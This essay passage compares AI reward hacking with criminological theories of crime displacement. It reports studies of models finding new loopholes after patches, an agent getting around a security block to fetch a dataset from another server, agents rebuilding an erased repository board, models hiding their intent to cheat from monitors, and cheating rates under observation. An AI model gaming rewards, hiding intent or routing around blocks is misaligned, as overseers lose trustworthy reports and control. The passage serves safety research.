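Police can do little to change an offender's motive. A model's tendency to cheat comes from training, so the equivalent of that lasting motive is reward the model can still get by another route. AI safety writers call the expected result the nearest unblocked strategy. The article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on the reference site Arbital, describes how people add a penalty to rule out a behavior they dislike, and how the system, once it has more options, settles on a very similar behavior that just escapes the penalty. The LessWrong forum post *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the new behavior may be just as dangerous.

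Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran the closest thing to a test. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or companies closed known loopholes. A model that was not told to look for loopholes proposed strategies and earned reward for good outcomes under the rules. After each round, the system turned every successful exploit into a new ban, and strategies that broke a ban earned no reward.

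In five of these environments, the researchers continued for 100 rounds. The best scores mostly came early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end. Later strategies often kept the old exploit and changed just enough to satisfy the ban's wording. In a separate test, multiplying the scoring penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. Liu and colleagues conclude that exploitation persists unless a patch repairs the reward itself.

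This is displacement, but the setup made it likely, because there was always reward to earn and most of the rules had several gaps. Another AI model simulated the consequences. The study also doesn't report how much of the benefit of patching was offset by later loopholes. The best scores came early, so those loopholes may have been worth less.

Unlike police, developers can remove the motive to cheat by repairing the scorer so that only honest work earns reward. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes the developers' attempt to do this. They had an agent search their coding tasks for ways to cheat, and it found many that the developers had never seen in training. They kept closing these loopholes until the agent could find no more, though a stronger model might still find some.

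Højmark and colleagues point out that training cannot penalize reward-seeking as long as the grader is right, so even a perfect grader may leave it in place.

### Choice

Offenders decide what to do next, but a model can move to another loophole during training without deciding to. It produces many attempts, some of which happen to use a loophole that is still open, and the training procedure makes attempts like those more likely.

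When Liu's team gave the same model the same growing list of bans without training it between rounds, it rediscovered 43% of the loopholes that real institutions had closed, compared with 61% when training continued. Selection during training therefore produced some of the shift to new loopholes that planning would produce in an offender. Harm can also move without intent among people, as it did with the lower tackles in English rugby.

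Agents can also change methods partway through a task, which looks more like an offender's choice. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of 18 documented incidents, describes an agent that tried to download a public dataset from an Australian health agency. Minutes after a security service blocked the download, the agent probed the site for a weakness, then fetched the same file from another of the agency's servers. In another incident, OpenAI's agents turned a software repository into a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which erased the board, and agents set it up again four days later.

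A developer can detect displacement caused by training by comparing versions of a model, but can detect displacement within a task only by checking the record of what each agent did.

### Coverage

Immobilizers took 8 to 14 years to reach half of all vehicles, so thieves could still turn to older cars without them. A developer that runs its own model can replace every copy at once, which leaves attackers no unpatched version to turn to unless the developer keeps old versions available or has let people download the model. But a patch covers only some kinds of task, as with the chat training that left misbehavior on agent tasks.

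How far a patch spreads seems to depend on how similar the faults are. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a defense in which one model learns to fool the scorer and a second, the auditor, learns to recognize when this happens. In later training, the auditor cuts the reward for answers that look like exploits. The researchers trained the defense on one fault at a time and then measured all three: sycophancy (here, giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding answers, and cheating on code tests.

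| Defense trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code cheating | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

Training against sycophancy cut length by about 91% as much as training against length itself, while training against code cheating cut it by only 31% as much. Sycophancy and padding also produce similar internal activity in the scorer, and code cheating produces a different pattern. The benefits therefore spread more to similar faults than to dissimilar ones, much as the benefits of crime prevention tend to spread most to adjacent streets. The table covers only three faults in small models, so the evidence for this pattern is limited.

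### Perception

Offenders often think a measure covers more than it does, so it can also reduce crimes it doesn't directly prevent. Clarke and Weisburd cite a university library whose new security system couldn't detect audiovisual cassettes. Thefts of cassettes fell as much as thefts of books, apparently because library users didn't know the cassettes were unprotected.

The model that stopped giving malicious answers after training on correct health advice resembles the library case, but the mechanism was probably different. The library's thieves feared getting caught. Wang and colleagues traced the model's bad behavior to an internal pattern shared by many kinds of misbehavior, so weakening that pattern reduced them all. A benefit with such a shared cause doesn't depend on a mistaken belief, so it shouldn't vanish when the model learns more about its tests.

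A model can instead learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Højmark and colleagues warn that training may teach a model only which behavior earns reward in each setting, in which case the good behavior will spread less to other settings. Offenders also learn where a measure stops, as drivers did in some drunk-driving crackdowns. But a driver rarely meets the police, while a model in training gets a score on every attempt, so a bluff about the risk of being caught probably won't work on the model for as long.

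Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether models behave differently when told that someone is watching. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with one test that contradicted the instructions. In half of the runs, a note told the model that a human auditor would review every file change. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of runs without the note and 75% with it. The DeepSeek and Qwen models cheated about as often either way, and the two Claude models never cheated. In the preregistered analysis, which pooled all five models, the effect of the note was not significant after correction. Kimi K3, which the researchers added later, cheated in 57 of 60 runs without the note and 26 of 60 with it.

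The models that responded to the note are reassuring only while someone is watching. Watching can also lead models to hide misbehavior. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalized models for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The models learned to hide the intention and kept cheating, rather like the prostitutes in Jersey City who left the street corner and had clients phone them instead.

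### Risk

A driver compensates because he feels safer, or because he has learned what his car can do. Nobody has shown that a model feels danger. Ozer and Nti ran an exploratory analysis of the three models in their original group that cheated. Repeated failure and criticism raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat to shut the model down left it at 67%. If models had something like fear for themselves, the threat should have had some effect, though the researchers make no claim about what models feel.

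Risk compensation therefore applies to the people around the model. A patch makes the model safer for them to use, so the model is like the car, and the developer who releases it or the user who relies on its work is like the driver. Hedlund's conditions apply directly to these people.

### Why the comparison may be too loose

Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that theories of how people learn crime from one another depend on human social life. Machine learning is a statistical process without guilt or empathy, and AI agents may copy each other far faster and more widely than people do. Campedelli also expects models to drift away from human behavior as developers train them on more text written by other models. A comparison with people that works today could therefore become less accurate with each generation of models.

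The experiments give this objection some support. Ozer and Nti gave seven models a standard test of human impatience, a series of choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the models' discount rate, the speed at which a delayed reward loses value, 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when the sentence followed the model's earlier answers. The researchers concluded that most of the effect was a response to the conversation and not a loss of self-control. Models' statements also predicted little about their actions. GPT-5.6 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, then cheated in 86% of the programming runs.

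Ozer and Nti added instructions saying that the specification took priority over a contradictory test, and that the model could leave the test failing and report the conflict. The models didn't cheat in any of the 280 runs, including 200 with models that had cheated before. This result fits poorly with the comparison to an offender, because a burglar doesn't stop when someone clarifies the rules. Much of what looked like a motive may have been a wrong guess about what the user wanted, and the remedy for that is better instructions.

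Existing technical explanations may also make criminology unnecessary. Lemieux and Abouzeid accept that reward hacking explains several of their incidents at least as well as criminological theory does. Their sample also includes only incidents that someone, usually the company itself, noticed and disclosed, so it can't show how often a blocked agent gives up. And there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two kinds of misbehavior, as there is for two city streets, so a critic could say that the idea of "nearby" misbehavior is loose enough to fit any outcome.

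### What the comparison predicts

The objection about guilt and empathy applies most strongly to theories of why people become criminals. Displacement research draws mainly on theories of opportunity, and Cohen and Felson took the supply of likely offenders as given. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that theories about opportunities and controls fit their incidents better than theories that depend on emotion or social attachment. Self-control theory, for example, would predict impulsive offenders, but some of the agents pursued a single goal for 10 to 34 hours.

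The comparison also yields testable predictions, one of which is that cheating will move to the loopholes a developer leaves open. The prediction fails for a model if a patched copy doesn't cheat more through those loopholes than an unpatched one. Liu's simulation supports the prediction, but nobody has yet run this test on the flawed scorers that developers use in training. A technical account of reward hacking can make the same prediction. Criminology adds the habit of measuring the neighboring area and a warning that a fall in the target may hide a rise elsewhere. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly recommend counting displacement after every countermeasure.

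The auditor experiment suggests an answer to the complaint about distance. If faults that look alike inside the scorer also improve together, researchers can use that similarity to choose a catchment before they see the results, then calculate a version of the weighted displacement quotient with the unpatched model as the control. Training against sycophancy cut sycophancy by 34 points and code cheating by 13, which gives a quotient of about +0.39. The strongest steering in Fischl-Lanzoni's experiment, which replaced much of the cheating with false reports, gives about −0.67. This calculation crudely assumes that a point of one fault does as much harm as a point of another, but it puts a spreading benefit and a displaced harm on one scale.

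The comparison fits best when people are the ones adapting, because the theories are already about people. An attacker who can switch to an open model and find a safeguard's limits by trying again is in the same position as the British car thief. A user who stops checking the model's output resembles a driver in a partly automated car, and a developer choosing what to release faces Peltzman's trade-off. But researchers have measured these human responses far less than they have measured patched models, which anyone with the parameters can copy and test in an afternoon.
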